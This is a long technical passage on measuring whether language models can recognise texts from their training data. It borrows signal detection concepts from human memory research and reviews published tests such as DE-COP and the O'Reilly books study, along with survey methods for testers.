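Both models fit the 400 ratings. The unequal-variance model, with a seen mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 1.2, matches all five hit rates to within about 1.5 percentage points. The two-process model, with R at 0.14 and d′ at 0.60, matches them to within 2.5 points. With 200 seen texts, a hit rate typically varies by about 3 points by chance, so we can't choose between the models from these data.

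To distinguish the accounts, experimenters have looked for tasks that depend mostly on recollection. In one such task, people judge whether two studied words appeared together or in different pairs. Both words are familiar either way, so familiarity helps little. Yonelinas's model predicts a U-shaped z-ROC for such a task, while the unequal-variance model predicts a straight line. Yonelinas and colleagues report U-shaped curves for judgments about word pairs, about where an item appeared or which voice spoke it, and about whether a word was singular or plural.

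They also argue that the asymmetry in ordinary recognition tests varies with separate measures of recollection, such as whether people can say where they saw an item. Longer study or more repetition raises the curve without changing its slope, while thinking about a word's meaning raises the curve and lowers the slope. A theory with one adjustable quantity can't explain both results, though the unequal-variance model has two.

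The unequal-variance account is weakest in explaining the extra spread. Spanton and Berry tried to increase the spread by varying how long items were shown, distracting people at irregular intervals, and mixing words that varied more in how common they were. None of the three experiments changed the estimated spread, although these manipulations weakly affected recognition. They point out that this counts against one explanation of the spread but does not refute the model, which only requires that the spread be larger.

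The dual-process and signal-detection accounts are also closer than their names suggest. In *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, Wixted and Stretch (2004) accepted that recollection and familiarity both exist, and proposed that each decision combines them into one overall strength. On that reading, the remaining disagreement is over whether recollection contributes separately to the decision. In *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007), Wixted acknowledged that both models describe the ROC accurately. *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* goes further and calls the two models alternative formulations of the same data.

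Someone testing models can use the slope without choosing between the two accounts, since the numbers in the table are the same under either. The evidence from word pairs seems strong for people, but it depends on there having been a study event with details they could retrieve.

### Remembering and knowing

Another way to look for two processes is to ask people about them. In the remember/know procedure, which Endel Tulving introduced in 1985, a person who calls an item "old" then says whether they remember some detail of encountering it or just know that they did.

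Haaf, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the remember–know task*, reproduce John Gardiner's well-known 1988 result. People who had processed words deeply said "remember" far more often than those who had processed them shallowly, but said "know" exactly as often. Deeper processing therefore appears to change recollection but not familiarity.

The objection, from the psychologists Donaldson and Dunn, is that "remember" and "know" may mark two levels of confidence in one kind of memory. A strong memory passes a high cutoff and gets "remember", and a weaker one passes only a lower cutoff and gets "know". If so, d′ should come out the same whether one counts "remember" alone or both responses together. Gardiner's figures pass that check remarkably well:

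| Words | Remember | Know | New | d′ from "remember" only | d′ from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply processed | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| Shallowly processed | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Not studied | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.88 | – | – |

A single strength with two cutoffs therefore explains the result, including the unchanged rate of "know".

A 1990 experiment by Gardiner and Java was harder to explain away. People said "remember" more than "know" for studied words and "know" more than "remember" for studied nonwords, but responded almost identically to unstudied words and nonwords. If people had only used different cutoffs for words and nonwords, their responses to the unstudied items should have differed too. Haaf and colleagues repeated the experiment with more participants and more items, in two laboratories whose leaders held different views of the theory. Three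 of their experiments failed to reproduce the reversal, and a single-process model fitted the results better. In another, they asked people whether they were sure or unsure, instead of whether they remembered or knew, and obtained Gardiner and Java's original pattern.

Yonelinas and colleagues reply that estimates from remember/know judgments usually agree with those from ROC curves and from tests of memory for context. But the responses also depend on the instructions. In one experiment in *Different definitions of the nonrecollection-based response option(s)*, redefining the other response options changed how often people said "remember" to items they had studied.

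The objection is stronger for language models. A model can write "I remember reading this" because people write such sentences, and training leaves it with no episode of reading to recollect. A tester who offers "remember" and "know" as answers should treat them as two more points on a rating scale and check how often the model answers "remember" for texts it has not seen.

### The mirror effect

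After studying a list of words, people are better at recognising the uncommon words on it than the common ones, and better at rejecting uncommon words that were not on it. In *Déjà vu experiences in healthy subjects are unrelated to laboratory tests*, participants recognised 88 percent of the rare words they had studied and 76 percent of the common ones, and correctly rejected 79 percent of unstudied rare words and 69 percent of unstudied common ones. Psychologists call this the mirror effect, because the kind of item that produces more hits also produces fewer false alarms.

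One explanation is that people know what they would remember. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* gives the example of a person's own name. People are more confident about whether their own name was on a list than about other names, even when it was absent, because they would have noticed it. Not remembering the name is evidence that it was absent only because they expect they would have remembered it.

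A model would need similar knowledge about itself to give a justified "no". The lack of a trace is informative for a text that would have left a strong one, such as a poem that appears on thousands of websites, but it means almost nothing for a notice that appeared once in a local newspaper. A tester can look for this ability by scoring famous and obscure texts separately. If the famous texts get more hits and fewer false alarms than the obscure ones, the model shows a mirror effect. If they get more of both, fame itself may be raising the ratings.

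### What carries over to language models

The formulas apply to any respondent's answers, however they are produced, because they require only ratings and correct labels. A d′ of 0.78 therefore has the same arithmetical meaning for a model as for a student. The psychological interpretation is much less secure, starting with the question itself.

In recognition experiments, "old" means "on the list you studied". A participant has seen the word "table" countless times but must decide whether it was on today's list. *Discrepancy attribution depends on retrieval context* describes a distinction between absolute familiarity, which a person brings to the experiment, and relative familiarity, which depends on the context. A model asked about its training has no separate study list, because the training in question is also the source of all its other familiarity. Comparing its ratings with those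 of the control model from the fine-tuning design gives something close to relative familiarity.

An experimenter also decides how often each word appears, whereas a training corpus may contain one text once and another ten thousand times. Suppose exposure left no trace of half the seen texts and raised the evidence for the other half by two standard deviations. The seen texts together would have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Spanton and Berry describe the same idea for people, as a mixture of attended and unattended items. Unequal copy counts alone can therefore produce a slope well below 1 in a model, so such a slope is not evidence that the model recollects anything. Separate ROC curves for texts seen once, four times, sixteen times and so on would show how much of the spread comes from repetition.

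Experimenters also control the share of old items, which outsiders don't know. Experiments commonly use half old and half new, as the 400-text example does. In that example, two-thirds of the model's claims are correct at a cutoff of 4 (120 of 180). If a tenth of the texts in some other collection were in the training data, only 18 percent of the claims would be correct at the same hit and false-alarm rates. Sensitivity and criterion would be unchanged, so neither by itself shows how far to believe a "yes".

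### Models as signal detectors

Rewards and penalties can move people's criterion without changing what they remember. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether sampling temperature does the same in a model. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. The software divides each possible token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

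Cacioli had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, a total of 168,000 trials. The "signal" was a correct answer and the "noise" a wrong one, so the study concerns knowledge of facts, not exposure to texts. The models gave no ratings. Instead, Cacioli used each answer's average log-probability per token as the evidence and sorted these values into bands, like points on a confidence scale.

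Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion, c, from as low as −2.88 towards −1.40, which is still liberal but less so. AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15, although the models had not become more knowledgeable. On one set of questions, a model's accuracy fell from 59 percent to 34 percent over the same range. Higher temperatures changed which answers the models produced and spread out their probabilities, so the remaining correct answers stood out more from the wrong ones.

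A yes-or-no familiarity question avoids part of this problem, because the text stays the same at every temperature. Changing the temperature is still a poor way to make a model stricter. If a tester reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, doubling the temperature might turn a 73 percent "yes" into 62 percent, but the texts stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. If the tester samples one answer per text, a higher temperature adds noise and moves both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate towards 50 percent.

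Instructions worked no better in Cacioli's study, where prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answering did not move the criterion in steps. The cautious prompt made two of the models refuse about a tenth of the questions, and it lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. A tester who wants fewer false alarms would therefore do better to collect ratings under one neutral prompt and choose a stricter cutoff afterwards.

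Chat training may leave a model's access to memory largely intact. Two versions of one model, with and without instruction training, had almost the same sensitivity, but the instruction-trained version's criterion was more liberal by 0.48. This suggests a change in willingness more than in discrimination, though it is only one pair of models. The z-ROC slopes were mostly between 0.52 and 0.84, and the instruction-trained models had the lower ones. The exact values are uncertain because a manual check found that the automatic scoring had marked about 30 percent of correct answers as wrong.

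### Lists in the prompt

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested models with an experiment much closer to the human one. They put a study list of facts such as "The lawyer is in the park" in the prompt, then asked about those facts and about new combinations of the same people and places. Most of their results come from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The model showed several effects found in human recognition memory. When each person and place appeared in two facts instead of one, its d′ fell from about 4.1 to 3.1; the corresponding human estimates are 3.92 and 2.45. Accuracy also fell as the list grew from 32 facts to 40, but repeating one fact did little harm to memory for the others. Replacing the words with nonsense strings slightly lowered hits and raised false alarms, a small mirror effect. Position in a short list made no difference, because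 the model recognised every studied word. Like people, it sometimes claimed to recognise unstudied words that were related to the list.

The most informative experiment used invented names for objects and places, so that the model could not rely on associations from its training. Cao and colleagues varied how many studied pairs each name belonged to, from one to 20. Hits stayed high, at 97 percent with one pair and 99 percent with 20, but false alarms, in which the model accepted new combinations of familiar names, rose from 17 to 53 percent.

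The value of c can change even if the respondent's rule does not, because c measures the cutoff from the midpoint between the two distributions, and that midpoint moves when the foils change. In these figures, the simple formulas give a fall in d′ from about 2.8 to 2.2 and a change in c from about −0.5 to −1.2, which could be misread as the model becoming far more willing to say "old". Cao and colleagues applied the same rule throughout, counting an answer as "old" whenever the model gave "old" a higher probability than "new". c changed because the evidence for the foils rose towards that cutoff, from an average log-odds of −4.7 to about 0.

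All of this concerns memory for the prompt. The study list is still in the model's input when it answers, so the model can compare each question with the listed words directly. It cannot consult its training text this way, because whatever remains of that text is in the weights. Near-perfect recognition of a list in the prompt therefore gives no reason to expect accurate reports about training data.

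Cao and colleagues put all the questions from a run into a single growing prompt. Between the first and last groups of questions, false alarms rose from 13 to 65 percent, while hits rose from 96 to 99 percent. If a model is asked about 400 test texts in one conversation, the earlier texts might likewise make it more likely to report the later ones as familiar. Starting a new conversation for each text removes that source of error.

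## Asking about one text at a time

A tester who starts a new conversation for each text must also choose an answer format, from a simple yes or no to the exact probability the model assigns to the word "yes". Finer formats preserve more of any evidence the model has, but some need access that a chat window does not provide.

### Yes or no

*Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker shows the model a sentence, asks whether it has seen the sentence before, and counts a "yes" as a sign that the sentence is among the examples in the model's prompt. A question about training data has to mention the training data explicitly, because "before" could also mean earlier in the conversation.

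This format works with any chat model, and the answers are easy to count. But they show the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at only one cutoff. The format also fails if the model has a default answer. If a model says "yes" to 97 of 100 seen texts and 96 of 100 unseen ones, its "yes" about a new text is almost no evidence that the text was in its training data. Answering "no" to every text is just as uninformative. Making the model pick the original from several altered versions would prevent it from defaulting to "yes" or "no".

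*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a model's denial of consciousness is no evidence if developers trained the model to give it, just as a trained claim of consciousness is no evidence. The same applies to a model that has learned to say it cannot identify its training data, even if its default "no" looks modest or honest. The paper also found that chat models lost most of their trained self-description when they received the task without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Someone testing an open model could likewise present the familiarity question as plain text for the model to continue. If a blanket denial disappears, it probably came from the model's training as an assistant, though the answers that replace it may be no more accurate.

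### Yes, no or unsure

Adding "unsure" as an answer option lets a model with no trace of a text indicate that it can't tell. Asking still requires only a chat window.

The way testers treat "unsure" answers can distort the score. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 30 of 100 seen texts, "unsure" to 50 and "no" to 20, while for 100 unseen texts the counts are 10, 40 and 50. If only "yes" counts as a claim, d′ is 0.76. If "unsure" counts as well, d′ is 0.84. If the tester drops the "unsure" answers, the hit rate is 60 percent, the false-alarm rate is 17 percent and d′ rises to 1.22, only because the difficult texts have been excluded. Keeping "unsure" as the middle of a three-point scale is safer, though the scale can still yield little information if a model answers "unsure" to nearly everything.

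The tester should leave refusals, such as "I don't have access to my training data", off the scale and report how often they occur, separately for seen and unseen texts. If the model refuses more often when a text looks like a modern novel, for example, leaving out the refusals would change the mix of texts as well as their number.

### A labelled scale

A scale might have six labels, from "certainly in my training data" to "certainly not in my training data". The tester can use such a scale in a chat window and examine several cutoffs, as in the 400-text example. A model may use only two or three of the labels, which the tester can check by counting how often each one appears.

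The labels should mention training data and avoid the word "familiar". In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could supply the ratings that psychologists normally collect from volunteers. In June 2025 they gave three of OpenAI's GPT models English and Italian metaphors, such as "Actors are masks", with nearly the same instructions that human raters had received. For familiarity, defined as how often the rater had come across an expression, the models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.50 to 0.64 in English and 0.20 to 0.65 in Italian. Ratings from GPT-4o, the largest model, were about as good as human ratings at predicting how quickly people could decide whether a metaphor made sense.

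That helps psychologists who need ratings, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret as evidence of exposure. GPT-4o may have rated an expression highly because the expression was common in its training data, or because it estimated that people would find it familiar. The study was not designed to separate these explanations, and common expressions would get high ratings either way. For a whole text, a model's exposure can differ from its estimate of how familiar people find the text. A model could reasonably call a school song "very familiar" because many articles say that every pupil knows it, even if none of them includes the words.

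The same study found that ratings were more repeatable through an API, the interface that lets programs send questions to a model. Mangiaterra and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and collected all the ratings twice, and the two sets correlated at 0.97 or higher. Through the ordinary ChatGPT website, where they couldn't control the temperature, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.91. Repeatable ratings can still be wrong, because a model may give the same default answer each time.

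If an API returns token probabilities, they can also be used to turn a coarse rating scale into a finer one. When asked to rate "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5-turbo gave "2" a probability of 0.768, "3" a probability of 0.195 and "1" a probability of 0.037. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results gives a score of 2.158. Two texts that both get a "2" in the chat window can therefore receive different scores.

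### A number from 0 to 100

The tester can treat a number from 0 to 100 as a probability. They can average it over a collection of texts, or compare it with how often texts given that number turn out to be in the training data and correct the scale if necessary. Asking for the number requires only a chat window.

The scale has only as many points as the model uses. If every answer is 5, 50, 80 or 95, the tester has a four-point scale. An answer of 50 is especially ambiguous, since it can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the model has no evidence.

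Stated numbers also depend on the wording of the question. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, studied confidence in the correctness of answers, not exposure to texts. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and dropped one whose answer was disputed. Their results show that a number a model writes in plain text can be informative. When a model stated its confidence along with its answer, the number separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet.

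They then held each answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again in two different ways. They asked for the probability that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100, and for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The table compares both with the model's original rating of the same answer.

| Model | Rewording | Average change in confidence | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
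|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being correct | 0.084 | 9 of 99 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being incorrect | 0.043 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being correct | 0.053 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being incorrect | 0.066 | 6 of 99 |

If familiarity reports are equally sensitive to wording, an examiner who removes every question rated 80 or above would remove a somewhat different set after rewording the prompt. Familiarity reports could well be more sensitive, since a single exposure usually leaves little evidence. The rewordings also changed the AUC, raising it for DeepSeek from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowering it for Sonnet from 0.959 to 0.927 or 0.909. But DeepSeek got only nine questions wrong and Sonnet eight, so those differences may be due to chance.

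A tester can ask about each text in three or four equivalent wordings, at least one of them reversed, then average the answers and report the spread. Repeating one wording is less useful, because a model that mistakes a text for a famous one may do so every time. In the trivia study, Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek repeated its original mistake all three times for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight.

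Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look worse than it is. Automatic grading marked four correct DeepSeek answers and three correct Sonnet answers as wrong, and each looked like overconfidence until a person checked it. In a familiarity test, labeling a text from the training data "unseen" would have the same effect.

### The probability of "yes"

Someone with access to token probabilities does not need the model to write a number at all. The tester asks a yes-or-no question and reads how likely the model is to begin its answer with each word:

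J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Fu and colleagues used this score to estimate whether a model can answer a question correctly, but the formula works for any yes-or-no question. If "yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "no" has 0.28, J is 0.12/0.40, or 0.30. J is continuous, so ties are rare, and one reading of the probabilities gives the same information as sampling thousands of answers. A default "no" is also less of a problem, because a model that says "no" to every text may still give "yes" a probability of 0.04 for some texts and 0.01 for others, and those differences might separate seen texts from unseen ones.

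In the example, the remaining 0.60 of the probability belongs to other words, perhaps including the "I" that opens a refusal. J would still be 0.30 if "yes" had a probability of 0.003 and "no" had 0.007, although the model would then almost never give either answer. The tester should therefore record the sum of the two probabilities along with J. The tester should also add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", which are different tokens.

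Open models provide all the probabilities. A commercial API may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. If "yes" has a probability of 0.90 and the least likely token on the list has 0.02, a missing "no" can have at most 0.02, so J is at least 0.98. This bound is enough to apply a cutoff, but not to rank several such texts.

Cao and colleagues scored "old" and "new" answers by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This score puts texts in the same order as J, and a score of 0 corresponds to a J of 0.5. It spreads out the extremes, where most texts will sit if the model has a strong default. Their average of −4.7 for one group of foils corresponds to a J of about 0.009, which is hard to distinguish from 0.002 on a plot of J but easy to distinguish on a logarithmic scale.

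J describes how the model tends to answer, not the probability that the text was in the training data. Only a test set of texts known to be in or out of the training data can show what share of texts with a J of 0.30 were in it.

J also changes if the model reasons before answering. Fu and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters write solutions to mathematics problems, then read J after longer and longer portions of each solution, asking whether the model could solve the problem correctly. As the solution grew, J moved towards 1 for problems where the model ended with "yes" and towards 0 where it ended with "no". Because they were predicting the model's own final verdict, the result shows that the model became more committed, not that it became more accurate. In a familiarity test, a model might reason that a passage sounds Victorian and that Victorian novels are usually in training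 data, and J would then reflect that argument. J is therefore worth reading both directly after the question and after any reasoning.

### A prompt that keeps the questions apart

For a chat model that has no access to the web, a tester could put the following text above each passage:

> The passage below may or may not have been in your training data, meaning the documents that developers used to train you. This conversation does not count.
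>
> 1. Do you know of the work this passage comes from? Answer yes, no or unsure, and name the work if you can.
>
> 2. How likely is it that your training data included this passage in these words, allowing for small differences in spelling or punctuation? Do not count summaries, reviews, translations or other parts of the same work. Answer with a whole number from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly).
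>
> 3. What is your answer to question 2 mainly based on? Choose one. A: I can continue the passage. B: The wording seems familiar, but I cannot continue the passage. C: I know about the work or its author. D: Texts of this age, kind or fame are usually in training data. E: I have no particular basis.
>
> 4. If you chose A, write the next sentence of the work.

Question 1 lets the model report what it knows about a work separately, so that this knowledge is less likely to inflate the answer to question 2. Question 2 states the rule used to make the answer key, so a tester who uses a different rule should change the question to match. Asking for the number before the reason keeps the stated reason from affecting the number, at least if the model doesn't reason beforehand. Question 1 could still influence the number by drawing attention to the work's fame. The tester can check for this by asking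 only question 2 for half the texts. A version for measuring J would also ask only question 2, with yes or no as the answer.

Answers C and D explicitly describe inference, and E identifies the 50s that mean "no idea". The tester can check A immediately by comparing the model's sentence with the real one. B is the most interesting answer and the hardest to check, because a model can choose it without any trace of the wording. But the tester can compare the numbers given with B to those given with D. If the B numbers separate seen from unseen texts no better, the stated reason adds no information.

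### One library's survey of its books

In May 2026, Source Library, a digital library of old books in many languages, tried to estimate how much of its collection AI models had seen in training. Its research note, *Did the AI Read This?* (2026), was AI-assisted and has not been peer reviewed. It has no confirmed labels showing which books were in the training data, because neither Anthropic nor Google publishes a list of the books used to train the surveyed models.

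The library drew a random sample of 1,000 from its 16,871 volumes with at least one page of machine-readable text. It counted a work as "in training" if the model had been exposed to it through any channel, including a modern translation, a scholarly citation or a Wikipedia summary. This definition is much broader than exposure to the text itself.

The library gave each book a prior, an estimate made before asking the models anything. It based the prior on a search of twelve catalogues for English translations, the list of translators and publishers, the age of the oldest translation and whether the Internet Archive held a scan. The prior was high for works with several published translations and low for works with no known translation.

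The library then asked two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, two questions about each book. The first was whether the model had encountered this specific book in its training data. The model could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and was told to distinguish knowing of a book from having seen its text. The second question asked for a sentence from the opening in the original language, or "unknown". Seeing the actual wording might have triggered faint recognition, but the models had to supply the opening themselves. Each prompt covered 28 books, so one answer could have influenced the next.

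Gemini answered "yes" almost every time. When asked for the opening of Cornelius Drebbel's *Tractatus duo de Natura Elementorum*, an alchemical treatise printed in Hamburg in 1621, it produced 680 characters of plausible Latin beginning "Cum omnia, quae sub Luna sunt". The real text begins "Cum discursus hic in manus tuas peruenerit". Haiku answered that it did not know. An older and larger Gemini model, 2.5 Flash, also did not make up text for unfamiliar works of this kind, so not all Gemini models invent text in this way.

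Source Library called Haiku unusually well calibrated because it reliably answered "no" for books that the library knew were obscure. But a model that based its answers only on obscurity would do the same. The library gave Haiku's answers more weight than Gemini's and used Bayes' rule to combine them with the prior into a posterior, an updated probability for each book. The published bands overlap, so the table separates them.

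| Posterior probability of being "in training" | Share of the sample | Estimated number in the whole library |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 42.9% | 7,240 |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 9.3% | 1,571 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 19.2% | 3,238 |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 7.5% | 1,264 |
| Above 0.90 | 21.1% | 3,559 |

Averaging the posteriors gives an expected share of 39 percent. The library's 95 percent interval for the number of books in the lowest band was 6,715 to 7,778. It accounts for random variation in which 1,000 books were drawn, but not for the possibility that the prior or the models' answers are misleading.

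The prior, which was based on the catalogues, agreed on its own with the final classification for 88 percent of books. In a separate analysis of 10,911 books, the 6,306 with no earlier English translation had an average posterior of 0.10, and the 2,866 with several translations averaged 0.83. The library took this as evidence that a book's publishing history strongly predicts whether it was in the training data. But the prior already included the publishing history, so much of the agreement follows from the method. The prior may also be wrong for a Latin book that nobody has translated, because a model can be trained on the Latin text.

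How far a model's answer should move the prior depends on how often the model gives that answer for seen books compared with unseen ones. Suppose the prior probability that a book was in Haiku's training data is 30 percent, and Haiku answers "no". If that answer is four times as common for unseen books as for seen ones, the probability falls to about 10 percent. If it is equally common for both, the probability stays at 30 percent. Measuring that ratio requires books already known to be in or out of the training data.

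The library also ran a continuation check on ten books it had classified as in training and ten it had not. It gave the model 80 characters of its own scanned text, asked it to continue, and compared the result with the next 300 characters using ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence two texts share in the same order, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete match). The "in training" books averaged 0.099 and the others 0.084, a negligible difference with so few books. Source Library concluded that recognising a work does not mean the model has seen the library's file.

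The check does not support treating the posteriors as probabilities of exposure to the text. It also does not show that the models had not seen these books. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* warns against drawing that conclusion from any failed extraction, and eighty characters of a scan with old spelling and reading errors is a weak cue. The survey may still be an easy way for a library to choose works that might be new to AI models, though it would choose nearly the same ones from the catalogues alone.

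### Asking the model to name the source

A stricter test is to ask the model to identify the text. The tester can mark the reply right or wrong, so a default "yes" doesn't count as a correct answer. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran classic experiments with language models in place of human participants. They gave a model the materials of an experiment, then asked whether it recognised the source and could name the authors or the paradigm (the standard type of experiment).

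They reported this check for two models and two studies. One was Joshua Knobe's 2003 study, in which people were much more likely to call a side effect intentional if it was harmful than if it was helpful. The other was a 1995 trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. The agreement score below is an estimate of the probability that the model's data and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists.

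| Model | Side-effect study: named the source | Agreement | Trust game: named the source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% of runs | 0.998 | 95% of runs | 0.293 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 5% of runs | 0.997 | 65% of runs | 0.353 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising a study is neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result. GPT OSS reproduced the side-effect result but almost never named its source, and both models usually identified the trust game but failed to reproduce its result. The four cases give limited support to that conclusion, but they do not support the paper's broader statement, covering ten models and twelve experiments, that models overwhelmingly recognise these studies.

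Naming the source can underestimate or overestimate a model's exposure to a text. The project assumed that such famous experiments were probably in the models' training data but didn't verify it. If GPT OSS had trained on Knobe's paper, its 5 percent would be a gross underestimate, perhaps because the model recognised the story without recalling the name. A model that learned about the trust game only from textbooks may still name its source.

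Translations make this second problem easy to see. *OWL* (2025) is a collection of 31,500 matching excerpts from 20 books in ten languages, and one of its tasks is to name the book and its author. Six of the languages, including Maithili and Tahitian, have translations made for the collection. A model trained before those translations were made can't have seen their wording, so if it names the book from one of these excerpts, it must be relying on the story, the characters or another version.

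### Random assignment followed by a question

The obvious experiment would be to randomly choose which texts to train a model on, then ask the model about all of them. No published study seems to have done this. Orhan knew which texts the models had trained on, as did Banaei and colleagues, but both studies measured memory from token probabilities. Source Library asked about training data without knowing the correct answers.

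Banaei and colleagues have already done much of the expensive work for such an experiment. They have chat-trained versions of both their model and the comparison model, and say they will release the checkpoints (saved copies of the models) and the test documents. Someone could ask both chat models about every document, using the comparison model as the control.

Their main group contains 4,832 pairs in which one document appeared once during the added training. With that many pairs, luck would typically move an AUC by only about 0.006, so even a score of 0.52 would be clear evidence of a small ability. The models have only about a billion parameters, so a failure to recognize documents seen once might not generalize to larger models. But the experiment also inserted some research papers up to 32 times, well beyond the number of repetitions needed to identify most of them from token probabilities.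 If the models' answers about those papers were still at chance, that would suggest the models remember the papers but can't report it.

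## Asking the model to pick or rank versions of a text

A model that answers "yes" to every text can't do so when it has to choose between two. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, a person sees one studied item beside one new item and is asked to pick the studied one. Psychologists use this format because a general readiness to say "old" applies equally to both items and favours neither. Tim and John, the two imaginary people with different cutoffs, would not need a cutoff here, so a psychologist could compare their scores directly.

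### Accuracy and the ROC curve

The person picks whichever item produces more evidence, and is right when that item is the studied one. If each pair joins a random seen item with a random unseen one, the share of correct choices is the chance that the seen item produces more evidence, which is the AUC, whatever the shape of the two distributions. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the difference between the two items' evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, which gives:

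accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

The model in the 400-text example had an AUC of about 0.70, so it should pick the seen text in about 70 percent of pairs if it uses the same evidence to compare texts as to rate them. Adding options lowers accuracy. With three unseen texts beside the seen one, it would be right about 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

In most forced-choice tests, a language model has to pick the original text from a set that also contains altered copies of it. Every option has the same subject, age and fame, so the model can't use these to identify the original. But the original may still stand out because it is better written, and a model with no memory of it could then score well above chance. The tester therefore has to run the same test on texts the model hasn't seen and compare the two scores.

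### Preferences for a position

Models often pick an option because of its position or letter. If the original is always option A, a model that always answers "A" gets a perfect score. The usual remedy is to ask about the same four options in all 24 orders. The original is then option A in six of them, and a model that always answers "A" scores 25 percent, the same as guessing.

Models' preferences for particular answer positions are hard to predict. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), which tests whether models have seen the questions in published benchmarks, measured these preferences with quizzes whose only correct answer was "none of the options". The preferences differed between models and between datasets, and on two datasets that Llama 2 had not seen, its position preference kept it from choosing "none". *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used a similar quiz but always placed the original text fourth,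 based on earlier findings about GPT models, and adjusted the score for position bias. It lists as a limitation that it also tested Google's PaLM 2, which the earlier work had not covered.

Shuffling the options keeps a preference for one position from inflating the score, but it cannot recover information that the preference hides. A model that answers "A" in every order scores 25 percent even if it has a strong trace of the text. Testing all 24 orders also takes 24 times as many queries as testing one. Four orders are enough to put the original once in each position, if each order shifts every option one place from the last.

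### DE-COP

The best-known test of this kind is *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The tester takes about 30 passages from a book, and another model writes three paraphrases of each. The tester then shows the model under test each passage among its paraphrases, names the book and author, and asks for the letter of the verbatim passage. The tester repeats this for all 24 orders of the four options, so 30 passages produce 720 answers. The book's score is the share of correct answers, which the tester compares with the scores of books published after the model's training data ends.

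If the tester can read token probabilities, DE-COP also corrects for the model's bias toward certain answer letters. On books the model has not seen, each letter should have an average probability of 0.25. If "A" averages 0.40 on those books, the tester subtracts 0.15 from the probability of "A" on every later question before taking the most probable letter.

Duarte and colleagues tried the method on 165 books, using passages of about 128 tokens. The suspect books were mostly bestsellers and other well-known works, and the unseen books were published in 2023 or later. The average AUC for separating the two groups was 0.921 across five models with available token probabilities. For suspect books, ChatGPT picked the original passage about 72 percent of the time and Claude 2.1 about 73 percent. On 50 research papers, half from 2023 and half from before 2022, the AUC was 0.908 for Claude 2.1,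 0.736 for Mixtral 8x7B and 0.726 for LLaMA-2 70B.

The groups differ in date, which could bias these scores. Das and colleagues expected the book set, which grew out of BookMIA, to share its flaws, though they did not run their blind classifier on it. A difference in date matters less here than in a yes-or-no test, because all four options come from the same passage. To bias the scores, it would have to make older originals easier to tell from their paraphrases. Duarte and colleagues checked for something like this by giving the task to ten people, who were right only 34 percent of the time and did better on the recent books, whereas the models did better on the older ones. But some of these people were not native English speakers and may have struggled with older prose.

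Claude 2.1's AUC also depended on the paraphraser: it was 0.948 when an earlier Claude model had written the paraphrases and 0.884 when ChatGPT had. A model may more easily rule out text that resembles its own. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that bestsellers are widely quoted online, so a model could recognise passages without having trained on the book.

### Thirty-four O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) is the most widely reported use of DE-COP. The study used 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, divided into 13,962 paragraphs of a little over 100 words. Tim O'Reilly founded the company, so he has an interest in the answer. The first 1,500 characters of every chapter and all of chapters one and four are free to read online. The rest is behind a paywall, so if a model recognises it, the developer may have obtained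 the book without paying.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases, and three OpenAI models answered each question with the options in all 24 orders. Rosenblat and colleagues averaged the results for each book and calculated how well the averages separated books published before a model's cutoff from later ones. Their main result is an AUROC, another name for AUC, of 82 percent. The brackets in the table show 95 percent intervals.

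| Model | Paywalled text, by book | Public text, by book | Paywalled text, by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) | 0.64 (0.63–0.66) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) | 0.50 (0.48–0.51) |
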